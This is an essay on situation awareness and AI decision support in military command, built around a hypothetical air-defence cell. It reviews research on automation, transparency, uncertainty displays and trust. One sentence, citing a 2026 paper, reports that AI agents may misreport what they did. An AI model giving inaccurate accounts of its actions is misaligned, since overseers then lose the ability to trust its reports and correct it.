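Feeding the flight schedule into the air-defence cell's classifier might correct the label on track 7, but the classifier would then be doing some of the liaison's work. After a year of correct labels, the liaison might no longer think to connect a late transport with an unidentified aircraft, even on a day when the schedule was wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a system becomes able to do more by itself, its operators get less practice and know less about the situation when they have to take over.

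### The out-of-the-loop problem

In the out-of-the-loop problem, people who monitor a task instead of doing it lose awareness and recover more slowly from failures. This can happen in three ways. People may look less often, because a screen that has been right all morning doesn't seem to need checking. They may look just as often but think less about what they see, like a passenger who has watched every turn of a route but couldn't drive it. Or the task may stop giving them feedback. A radar operator who writes down each track's code will notice when a code stops. If software logs the codes, the operator may see only a score rise from 0.61 to 0.87, with no sign of the cause.

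Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in a 1995 experiment in which people made navigation decisions with an expert system, software that applies rules written by specialists. Some participants worked alone. For the others, the system recommended an answer, acted if they agreed, acted unless they objected, or did everything. The system then failed, and they had to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took to decide and tested their awareness with questions.

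People who had worked with more automation tended to know less about the situation and took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who had kept some control lost less awareness than those under full automation. Level 2 awareness (comprehension) fell, but level 1 (perception) did not. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause, because level 1 scores should also have fallen if people had stopped looking. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a laboratory session is too short to show how attention fades over a night watch or how skills fade over months.

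### Which part of the work the machine takes

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four stages of a task that automation can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The first two roughly correspond to the three levels of situation awareness, and the last two come after those levels. The four jobs of AI decision support fit the stages as follows.

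| Job | Stage | What a person may stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and combining | Gathering, and analysing once the system names an object | Plotting tracks and comparing reports |
| Flagging and ranking | Analysing, and choosing if people just work down the list | Deciding which track matters most |
| Proposing courses of action | Choosing | Working out what the cell could do |
| Summarising and drafting | Gathering and analysing, and choosing if the draft is an order | Reading the original reports |

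None of these jobs includes the fourth stage, because a decision support system leaves the decision to a person. AI agents complicate this, since an agent that redirects a drone to get a better view has already acted, even if nobody has fired a weapon.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues examined the effects of automating more of a task. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

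The correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. Ignoring ties, performance was better in the more automated of two conditions about three times in four during routine work, and worse about two times in three after a breakdown. The researchers found no level of automation that gave the benefits without the risk.

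An example with invented numbers shows why this trade-off is hard. Suppose the cell identifies 90% of tracks correctly without the classifier. The classifier is right about 95% of tracks, and people using it correctly identify 99% of the tracks it gets right but only 40% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to about 96%. But on the tracks the classifier gets wrong, they make six times as many mistakes as they would without it (60% instead of 10%), and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is likely to be among those tracks.

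The meta-analysis gives weaker evidence about awareness itself. The correlation was −0.29, which only just passed a one-sided test of significance. Of the 11 studies with relevant data, five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as evidence of poor awareness. This is the circularity Flach complained of, because people can follow wrong advice for other reasons.

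The clearest lesson for designers is that the trade-off seems sharpest when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This is probably because people who choose for themselves must work out what the information means, so they are better prepared to continue without the machine.

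However, the figure of −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six studies, both by the same group in Berlin. One was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated of three aids. The boundary is a plausible design rule, but two studies are weak evidence for it.

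Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three studies used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so a pattern found in a laboratory task may not hold in a complex system. Their argument is a good reason to test each command system with its actual users, but it doesn't suggest that automating choices is safe.

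Automation can also give wrong answers without breaking down. If the classifier's screen goes dark, the cell knows it has to manage alone, but if the classifier wrongly labels a transport "hostile", everything appears to be working. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman studied this kind of failure in 2007. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command task. They used either an aid that organised the information or one of three aids that helped with the decision, and the aids were right 80% or 60% of the time.

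Reliable aids made people faster. When aids were 80% reliable, wrong output reduced accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information aid, probably because people using the information aid still had to make the choice and could notice that something didn't fit. At 60% reliability, the information aid lost this advantage and wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds, so limiting AI to analysis is not a complete safeguard.

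Leaving people a small part of an automated task may help them stay alert. In the simulated targeting task reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who also had a separate monitoring task. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer also released it. This suggests that they were more alert, but it doesn't show that they understood the targets better.

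The boundary between information and decision also depends on an organisation's rules. If the cell has orders to fire at any hostile aircraft that ignores a warning, classifying an aircraft as hostile largely determines whether the cell fires. A designer who called the classifier an information aid would describe the software correctly, but not how the cell uses it.

### What people need to know about the AI

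Someone who works with automation has to keep track of it as well as the outside world. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is much steeper. If so, they were wrong about what the automation was doing.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee that Endsley chaired, says people need to be aware of an AI system's status, goals, tasks, confidence, likely next actions and ability to do the job, and of the validity of its data. For a commander, this means knowing what the system is doing, what data it has and where it fails.

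The commander of the air-defence cell can see the classifier's label on the screen. But the commander doesn't know that the classifier has no flight schedule, that it doesn't use codes an aircraft sent earlier, or that its developers trained it on very few aircraft with broken transponders. Any of these facts would be a good reason to ask the liaison about missing flights before trusting the classifier's score of 0.87.

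A system's activity and the data it has can change within seconds, so a person has to keep checking them. Knowing where the system fails depends mostly on a good mental model of it, which takes time to build and may soon be out of date if the Pentagon replaces systems as quickly as it plans to.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people carried out a simulated reconnaissance mission with an AI agent. Some had read documentation about it, some had trained with it, and some had no preparation. The researchers used SAGAT to test what participants knew about the mission, and a separate three-question quiz to test whether they could predict the agent's behaviour. Separate tests make sense because someone can know where an agent is without knowing what it will do next. Participants who read the documentation adopted good team strategies fastest, but it also made them cautious in ways that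 limited their scores. Those who had trained with the agent experimented more but felt they understood less about how it worked. A headquarters would probably want both kinds of preparation.

SAGAT questions can also be about the AI itself. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, researchers showed 100 people replays of drives in Las Vegas, pausing the replays to ask about matters such as what the car's software was taking in. In a military trial, researchers could likewise ask officers which sensors a system was using when it produced a recommendation.

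Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than users can review them. The agents may also misreport what they did. Users have their own task to finish as well, so monitoring the agent takes attention away from the situation. Their position paper reviews other people's evidence, but its description of the workload is convincing. Showing users everything an agent does would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

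### Why a summary can leave its reader out of the loop

A language model's summary can give someone the meaning of a situation without the facts behind it. Suppose the cell receives twenty messages in ten minutes. The radar operator reports a lost code, the airfield reports a late transport, and the rest concern weather, fuel and other tracks. A model summarizes them as "One probable hostile approaching from the north; friendly traffic normal apart from minor delays."

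A commander who reads this summary has a level 2 interpretation but has perceived almost none of the level 1 elements. The summary is true, because one late transport is a minor delay. But it omits the code and the type of aircraft, so the commander can't see that the two messages belong together. If someone then reports a transport in trouble, the commander has no earlier detail to connect it with.

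A correct summary has a milder version of the same weakness. Someone who reads only the conclusion, instead of building a picture from the facts, may not know which facts it depends on and may keep believing it after one of them changes. Projection also suffers, because the reader can't work out how a small change would affect what happens next.

Human staff officers also summarise reports, but they have usually spent hours following the subject, and a commander can ask them what they found surprising. If software writes the summary and an officer only forwards it, perhaps nobody on the staff has read the original reports.

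Experiments on civilian readers suggest that the effect of AI summaries on comprehension depends on the reader and on what the summaries are compared with. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts, probably because the summaries omitted critical details. *ReLay* (2026) found that 50 people understood research better with interactive AI summaries than with fixed summaries written by humans. The AI summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398.

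These results are compatible, because *ReLay* compared two kinds of summary with each other and neither with the original. Commanders and staff officers are skilled readers of military reports, so Etkin's result probably applies better to them. It would still be worth testing whether letting readers ask follow-up questions restores some of the missing detail. Asking questions would help most when the reader already suspects that something is missing.

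Scepticism may do little to protect people from an AI summary's influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often influenced people's decisions even when those people had marked the summaries as unhelpful. A commander could sincerely claim to have ignored a summary and still have started from its description of the situation.

### Teammate or tool?

The National Academies report responds to a growing expectation that AI will work as a teammate that anticipates people's needs, provides back-up, keeps its goals in line with theirs and reports on its progress. The report says people and AI will therefore need shared situation awareness. In a 2023 article, Endsley sorted what they need to share into knowledge of the task, of one another and of how they are dividing the work.

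The best argument for treating a machine as a teammate is that it makes designers think about communication. Designers who think of a classifier as a tool may consider only whether its labels are accurate. If they think of it as a teammate, they also have to consider whether it should warn the commander that it has no flight schedule, and whether a busy commander would notice the warning.

Critics think the word "teammate" leads people to expect too much of machines. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people expect of teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the metaphor leads designers to imitate people when they should be building powerful tools that people control. The metaphor may also obscure who is responsible for a mistake.

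Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, go further and argue that such systems cannot develop shared awareness with people at all. They give three reasons:

- The systems lack requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to cope with everything the environment might do.
- They can't reason counterfactually about what would have happened if something had been different.
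- They have no algedonic feedback, signals like pain and pleasure that show when things are going badly or well.

The first reason describes a limitation that people also have, so the difference is one of degree. The second fits a simple classifier much better than a current language model, which can answer "what if" questions, although not always reliably. The third is a real difference, because the classifier loses nothing if the cell shoots down a transport. But that difference doesn't rule out a person and a machine holding the same correct information about where the aircraft is. The argument is conceptual, and would be more persuasive with a test that such systems keep failing.

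Much of this dispute is about the word "teammate", and designers can get most of the benefits without using it. A smoke alarm signals when its own battery is low, for example, and nobody thinks of it as a colleague. But the word matters if it changes what users expect. An officer who thinks of the classifier as a teammate may assume that it would alert them to anything odd, when it has no means of doing so.

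The phrase "the machine's situation awareness" is similarly ambiguous. In engineering, it usually means a stored description of the machine's surroundings. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* describes systems that score and weight the elements of a situation, and suggests doing the same for robots. Engineers can compare such a description with the real surroundings, whether or not the robot understands it.

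The National Academies report adds two further meanings. An AI system may hold a model of its human teammates, such as an estimate that an operator is overloaded. It may also have "self-awareness", which the report defines as tracking its own performance and limitations and explicitly separates from consciousness. A classifier that lowered its score when a sensor failed would have some self-awareness in this sense.

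Endsley's committee wrote that both humans and AI systems would need to develop awareness, which fits awkwardly with her objection to attributing awareness to equipment. It is clearer to say what information the machine has stored and how accurate that information is.

The SAGAT questions from the air-defence example also apply to the classifier. It keeps no history, so it can't determine whether track 7 sent a friendly code in the last ten minutes. It classifies the track as an attacker and predicts that the track will continue towards the cell. The commander gave the same two answers. Because both are wrong, the human and the machine do not have shared situation awareness, even though they agree closely.

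### Experiments with current AI

*Measuring Situation Awareness* says that AI-driven displays can improve awareness when their information is transparent and comprehensible. Experiments from 2026 suggest that improving awareness is harder when people supervise more at once. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality sand table, a miniature landscape that a pilot can use to direct a fleet of drones. As the fleets grew, SAGAT scores for perceiving the mission rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but scores for comprehension fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

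Endsley and Kiris also found that comprehension declined but perception did not. The cause may be different, because the pilots had more drones to think about, whereas people in the 1995 experiment had less to do. Both results are reasons not to judge a display only by whether users can find things on it.

Other military simulations rely partly on self-reports. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), participants protected a convoy using drones and software that tracked their eyes and drew attention to things they might miss. One said the messages made them feel "a little more secure and aware", but most did not attribute differences between their two trials to the software. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), which also involved protecting a convoy, used SART, a self-rating that is a poor guide to what people know. Its design also includes a more useful test. When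 the convoy reached a set location, the experimenters called participants back to their screens, where they had to regain awareness quickly and make a decision. Officers returning to a headquarters that has been running on AI will often have to do the same.

Research on students shows the passive-processing problem more directly. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students wrote code with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 22 of the 26 who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used it. At a later test, 12 of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with one of those who had worked without AI. The AI users took 5.9 minutes on one task instead of 11.4, so some of the difference may come from spending less time with the code. Recalling a line of code is also very different from understanding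 a battle, but the study does show that people may remember little of the work they submit.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes another experiment that took the AI away, much as Endsley and Kiris did. In it, 201 people answered reading questions, and 104 of them could consult GPT-5 on the first five. Everyone then answered three more without help. The paper presents the results as consistent with its earlier experiments in mathematics, where people who had used AI performed worse without it and gave up more easily. The results agree with the older finding about returning to manual work and extend it from control tasks to reading, which takes up much of a staff officer's day.

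Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people do not always drift out of the loop without noticing. Participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and some knowingly left the evaluation to it. One said "I do not think it is an awareness problem." Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, including a participant who became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The older experiments assigned people to a level of automation, so they could not show people choosing how much to rely on it. An officer with a hundred messages may be right to let software deal with most of them as routine, but has to decide which ones are routine before reading them.

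## Designing AI decision support around what commanders need to know

In *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, Endsley argues that designers should start with the decisions people have to make and work back to the data. Designers of military displays often start with the data they have instead. They give each new sensor or program its own window, and the user has to find, sort and combine the information. AI makes it more pressing to start with decisions, because software can now produce conclusions as well as data faster than a commander can read them.

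### From a commander's goal to the display

Her method, goal-directed task analysis, starts with goals, then identifies the decisions they require and the knowledge needed for each decision. Researchers use the same method to write SAGAT questions. Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues add in *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams* that analysts also record how a person has to combine the facts for each decision.

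Endsley gives the example of an analyst who uses aerial and satellite pictures to answer requests for information. To decide how to meet a request with the sensors available now, the analyst has to project whether those sensors can do it (level 3). That projection depends on how the weather will affect the sensors (level 2), which depends on the weather conditions and the area each sensor covers (level 1).

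The air-defence commander's main goal is to protect the area without shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft. One subgoal is to deal with an unidentified aircraft, which involves deciding whether to fire at track 7 now or wait. An analysis of that decision might look like this:

| Level | What the commander needs to know | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How long the decision can wait | A countdown to the last useful moment to fire |
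| 3 | What the aircraft may do before then | Its possible paths, including a turn towards the airfield |
| 2 | What it probably is, and what else it could be | The leading explanations, with the evidence for and against each |
| 2 | Whether anyone has checked the other explanations | Checks the cell has made and checks it has not |
| 1 | Where it is and how it is moving | Its position, height, speed and heading |
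| 1 | Which missiles are ready | A count |

The countdown is probably the most useful item, and "hostile, 0.87" doesn't include it. Suppose an attacker could release its weapons 8 kilometres from the cell, and a defending missile needs a minute to reach the attacker. Track 7 is 40 kilometres away and covers 8 kilometres a minute, so it will reach the release point in four minutes and the commander has three minutes to fire. The transport's crew intend to turn towards the airfield in two minutes. A commander who can see the deadline has time to question the liaison, and will also see the turn a minute before the deadline.

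Officers in other roles need different displays. In *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams*, Bolstad, Riley and colleagues applied the method to several officers in an Army brigade to find out what each one needed. A map of unit symbols shows very little of the information on Endsley's list for command roles, which includes deviation from the plan and combat readiness at level 2, and the effect of friendly actions on the enemy's options at level 3.

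One of Endsley's design principles is to present level 2 information directly, so that people do not have to work it out. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people lose comprehension when a machine interprets for them. The conflict is smaller when the interpretation is a calculation that anyone could check. The countdown saves the commander some arithmetic and hides nothing important, but the label "hostile" replaces a judgment that the commander can't reconstruct from it. The principle is therefore safer for the countdown than for the label, unless the evidence for the label appears beside it.

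Another weakness of the method is that the same analysis determines both what the display shows and what the SAGAT questions cover. If the analysts never learn that overdue flights matter, the display will omit them and the test will not reveal the omission. A trial that also counts wrong decisions is more likely to reveal it.

### Passing on the source and age of information

In the air-defence cell, the identification officer and the liaison are responsible for transponder codes and flight schedules, so the commander doesn't need to study either, but does need to know whether anyone has compared them. This requirement comes from the models of team awareness and is why the table includes a list of checks. The National Academies committee similarly recommends fitting displays to each role while letting people see what their colleagues know and conclude. Users could switch this view on when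 they needed it, to avoid filling every screen with everyone's data.

The models of system awareness add the requirement that conclusions reach the commander with their source and age. Without these, more detail disappears on the way, as when the lost code becomes "probably hostile." The commander's screen could instead show "Hostile, 0.87. Classifier, 20 seconds ago. Radar data only. Flight schedule not checked."

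The source matters because the commander gets the classifier's label both from the screen and through the officer. If enemy and friendly aircraft are equally common, one report of this strength leaves a 13% chance that the aircraft is friendly, while two independent reports would leave about 2%. A commander who mistakes the repeated label for a second opinion will be far too sure. Tracing the source also helps against an enemy who feeds false signals to one sensor, because several reports that depend on that sensor can look like confirmation.

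Age matters more for some facts than others. If an aircraft is flying at 8 kilometres a minute, a position that is 90 seconds old is wrong by 12 kilometres, whereas this morning's flight schedule may still be accurate. A display could therefore fade an old position quickly without fading the schedule.

### What the software reveals about itself

Endsley counts it as an advantage that goal-directed task analysis is independent of technology, since it records what people need to know and not how they find out. For the same reason, the analysis can miss what they need to know about the technology itself. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, addressed this gap with a model developed largely at the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Their model borrows Endsley's three levels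 but applies them to what an interface reveals about the agent:

- **What the agent is doing:** its current state, goals and proposed actions. The classifier is labelling track 7 as hostile.
- **Why:** its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The track does not answer challenges and is heading for the cell.
- **What it expects, and how uncertain it is:** the predicted outcome and the chance of success or failure. The classifier expects track 7 to keep its heading, but its developers had few examples of aircraft with broken transponders.

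Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. That could work for a robot choosing between two roads. In the air-defence cell, it would leave out the most useful line, the reasons, which show that the classifier has treated silence as a sign of an enemy and ignored the earlier code. Designers can safely leave out the reasons only if the expected outcome would also reveal the mistakes they are worried about.

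Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust the agent less. This standard is useful when reading the experiments, many of which report higher trust as a benefit.

### Do people decide better with a transparent agent?

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, so someone who always chose it would have been wrong in nine of the 24 missions.

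Performance, trust and usability ratings rose as transparency increased, while workload and response time did not. The design is particularly relevant to command because the agent's errors came from information that its reasoning did not include, much as the classifier lacked information about the overdue transport. However, the agent was wrong so often that participants had good reason to examine every plan.

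The results were more mixed in a later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which covered 17 experiments in safety-critical work, about half of them military. The results depended on what people had to do. In six experiments, people responded to an agent's proposals, as a commander does with a course of action. Three of these six found that transparency helped people accept more right proposals and reject more wrong ones, and none found that it added to workload. The effects on response time went in both directions. In the six experiments where people only monitored an agent, the benefits were unclear.

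Only nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and only one of the six on proposals did. That experiment found an improvement with SAGAT but not with SART. So there is some evidence that transparency helps people choose between plans, but almost none on whether it helps them understand the situation better.

Where an explanation appears may matter as much as what it contains. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three of the reviewed experiments with licensed nuclear operators. Explanations next to the relevant components lowered perceived workload and helped operators notice problems. In the third experiment, an agent ran much of the plant and separate screens showed its activities. Those screens brought no benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant, possibly because the screens drew their attention away. This experiment also used a different kind of automation, so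 the screens may not fully explain the result. Still, a command system that shows its reasoning in a separate window could draw commanders' attention away from the situation in the same way.

Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people without relevant expertise, mostly students or local residents. Van de Merwe and colleagues also warn that some samples were small, with as few as ten participants. Their conclusion that transparency is promising seems fair, but it is not enough to assume that transparency will help in a particular headquarters.

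### When explanations help, and when they only raise trust

An overall accuracy score can hide which mistakes an explanation prevents. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured these mistakes separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions such as rain changed these values. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, it also showed which conditions it had included and how it had calculated each value. If the software had missed the rain, its calculation lacked the rain symbol, and a student could notice the omission by looking at the map.

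Among students who got no information about the software's confidence, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%. Rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. In 100 missions with 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones, students with explanations would accept about four more of the right ones. They would still accept about seven of the wrong ones, even though the explanations contained evidence of the errors.

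The same group had chosen correctly 84% of the time in practice missions without advice. The missions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wrong advice led some students away from an answer they would have found alone.

Explanations seem to help people reject wrong advice when they already expect errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used a similar task and varied how reliable the software was. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software but not from the more reliable software. People may not read an explanation closely when they expect the advice to be right. If so, explanations will do least to prevent mistakes when commanders use reliable systems, which are the ones they have good reason to prefer.

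More explanation can also raise trust without improving decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a version of the vehicle task with no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount. The medium amount showed only the final values the software had calculated, while the large amount also showed how it had calculated them. The fuller display raised average trust from 2.14 to 2.57 on a five-point scale. It did not significantly improve students' choices or their ability to tell whether the software's information was accurate.

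The fuller display did help students make correct decisions about four seconds faster, and they reported less workload. But their higher trust was not evidence of better judgment. Some experiments found that more transparency did harm. In one by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, it left people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another, from van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots who saw more of the software's reasoning checked its proposed plans less. Less checking is efficient if the explanation answers the pilots' questions, but it is dangerous if the explanation only seems to answer them.

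All of this evidence favours explanations that people can check against something outside the software. An identification officer told that an aircraft is "hostile because it did not answer" can check why it did not answer, which could have more than one cause, but "hostile because its features resemble those of hostile aircraft" gives the officer nothing to look up. Trials should also report acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice separately, since Tatasciore and colleagues' explanations improved only the first.

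### Showing uncertainty

A display can show the software's confidence, such as the classifier's 0.87. This number should help people decide which advice to examine, but experiments have had mixed results.

Tatasciore and colleagues showed about half of their students a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the software was 90% confident and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and both figures matched how often it was right. Students sensibly relied more on the advice when the software was highly confident. They accepted 91% of the right advice when it was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident, and they rejected 64% and 74% of the wrong advice, respectively. Overall, however, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

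Of every 50 highly confident recommendations, 45 were right, and at these rates students made the correct choice about 44 times, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation. Of every 50 somewhat confident ones, 30 were right, and students chose correctly about 41 times, so their own checking helped much more there. The labels showed students where to check but didn't make them better at it, since students with labels caught wrong advice only about as often as those without, who rejected 73% of it.

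A confidence score indicates how often the software is likely to be wrong, but the commander still has to consider the consequences of each mistake. Accepting all highly confident advice might be reasonable when choosing between two vehicles, but it would be reckless if the five errors in 50 involved friendly aircraft.

People can also react too strongly to low confidence. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used software to help them deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

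Showing uncertainty may also have a limited effect on trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty to a transparent interface did not raise operators' trust any further. It can still be worth including, because the purpose is to help people choose when to rely on the agent.

How a display presents uncertainty also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested two ways of showing how sure target-recognition software was about each object on a common operational picture. One put the probabilities in a label that was always visible, and the other showed them only when users held the pointer over a dot. The researchers tested awareness by pausing a simulated operation at decision points, and the permanent labels gave the best results.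 The sample was small, and labels take up space, so the result may not hold for a map with hundreds of objects. The result is plausible, though, because people under pressure are unlikely to check for uncertainty they have no reason to suspect.

It also helps commanders to know where the uncertainty comes from. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish confidence in a recommendation from uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. The classifier's score of 0.87 gives the commander a reason to hesitate but no guidance on what to do next, whereas "a failed transponder would look the same" gives the commander something to ask the liaison about.

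### When more information does not help

Source, age, reasons, forecasts and probabilities all take time to read. The experiments on transparency mostly found no increase in workload, but participants usually had one decision to make at a time.

Marusich and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*, tested whether more information improves decisions in a simulated command task. In their first experiment, individuals received different amounts of information. In the second, two people worked in different roles, and the researchers varied both the amount of information and what participants learned about the reliability of its sources. All of the added information was relevant to the task, but it did not improve performance in either experiment. In the second experiment, it also lowered participants' ratings of their own awareness.

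The finding on performance matters more than the self-ratings. It counts against the assumption that a commander who receives more relevant data will decide better. Extra information can still help, since one fact about an overdue transport would change the decision in the air-defence cell. Goal-directed task analysis offers a way to choose what to put on the commander's screen, where a fact belongs only if it could change one of the commander's decisions.

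Marusich and colleagues also found that incorrect information about a source's reliability reduced performance and awareness. Labeling a failing sensor as reliable on a display may therefore do more harm than showing no label.

### What the Nellis trial did not measure

Reports of AI-written plans tend to feature speed and output quality, which are easier to measure than understanding. The headline result of the Nellis trial, for example, was that software produced plans in under a minute and 97% were viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The software had the advantage of data that its vendor had prepared.

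Even without that advantage, the comparison would be incomplete, because it leaves out the time experienced planners needed to check the software's options. If checking a plan took 12 minutes, the commander would have a usable plan after 13 minutes instead of 19, a saving of six minutes rather than 18. Although only 3% of the plans are unworkable, planners have to check every plan because nobody knows beforehand which ones will fail.

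Viability is also a low standard, because a workable plan may still lead to heavy losses or be obvious to the enemy. The human score seems too low to reflect planners' normal work, since their headquarters would have noticed if more than half their plans were unworkable. The time limit, the format or the scoring may have suited software better than people, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

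The most important omission is whether the humans understood the plans, which neither of the reported scores would detect. A planner who spends 19 minutes on a problem learns that fuel is tight, that one route depends on a single tanker aircraft, and that two obvious ideas do not work. The planner keeps some of that knowledge even if the plan is bad. An officer who receives a finished plan has to get it by asking questions. War on the Rocks notes that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. It adds that better models may make the problem worse, because coherent writing can hide a weak assumption.

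A fairly inexpensive follow-up trial could measure understanding. Some planners would write their own plan and others would review one from the software, with only viable plans going forward so that both groups started with a workable plan. The testers would ask the planners which assumption their plan most depended on. They would then remove the tanker and record how long the planners took to notice that the plan had failed, and whether they could repair it without the software. Giving both groups some false reports would test for another weakness that doesn't show up with prepared data, since an enemy will use decoys and fake signals.

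If the reviewers did as well as the authors, the case for AI planning would be much stronger. If they did worse, the software might still be worth using when a plan must be ready in five minutes, but a headquarters would know what it was giving up.

### Should the software recommend anything?

Software could also show its analysis and leave the choice to the commander. Evidence on stages of automation gives this some support, because people seem to cope worse with failures once a machine chooses for them. Someone who has to decide without a recommendation has more reason to examine the information. A recommendation may also discourage people from considering options the software has not listed.

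Gegoff and colleagues tested this idea. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one. The two groups with extra information saw it both with and without the recommendation, and also had to judge the information's accuracy.

Without recommendations, students judged the accuracy of the information slightly better (94% versus 93%), but they chose the best vehicle in 85% of missions, compared with 89% when they had a recommendation. They also took about a second longer to make correct decisions. Extra information improved choices only when a recommendation accompanied it, although the researchers had expected it to help more without one.

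This is the best available evidence against withholding recommendations, but the setting was unusually favourable. Students learned after every mission whether the software had been right, which commanders rarely learn. Everything relevant to the choice was also on the screen, so although the software sometimes miscalculated, it never lacked a decisive fact that someone else in the room knew.

The air-defence cell has both kinds of problem. Choosing which missile to fire at a confirmed attacker depends on range, readiness and stock, and the software can have data on all three. A recommendation would save time, and anyone could check it. Identifying track 7 depends on something only the liaison knows, which the classifier can't include in its score, so the software would do better to show both explanations, the evidence for each and the checks nobody has made.

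A display can steer an officer even without a recommendation. A red symbol already suggests an enemy, and the order in which Patriot officers received information was enough to change their decisions. A designer who lists an aircraft's silence first and its earlier friendly code fifth is therefore steering the officer. A trial should test the layout as carefully as the advice, using some aircraft that look hostile but are not.

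## Over-trust, under-trust and calibrated reliance

If a trial of the air-defence cell ends with two simulated friendly aircraft shot down, the commander may have relied on the classifier too much, by accepting its "hostile" labels, or too little, by overruling its "friendly" labels. Telling the commander to be more sceptical of AI would help in the first case and do harm in the second. A score that counts only wrong decisions would not distinguish the two cases.

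### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. An identification officer with forty tracks to sort may follow a classifier despite distrusting it, because there is no time to do anything else. Whole organisations can also come to rely on systems they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, considers it a serious problem that officers can approve systems they do not trust.

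Some definitions merge trust and reliance. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition is convenient for a survey, but it leaves no word for the attitude of an officer who believes in a system but never uses it.

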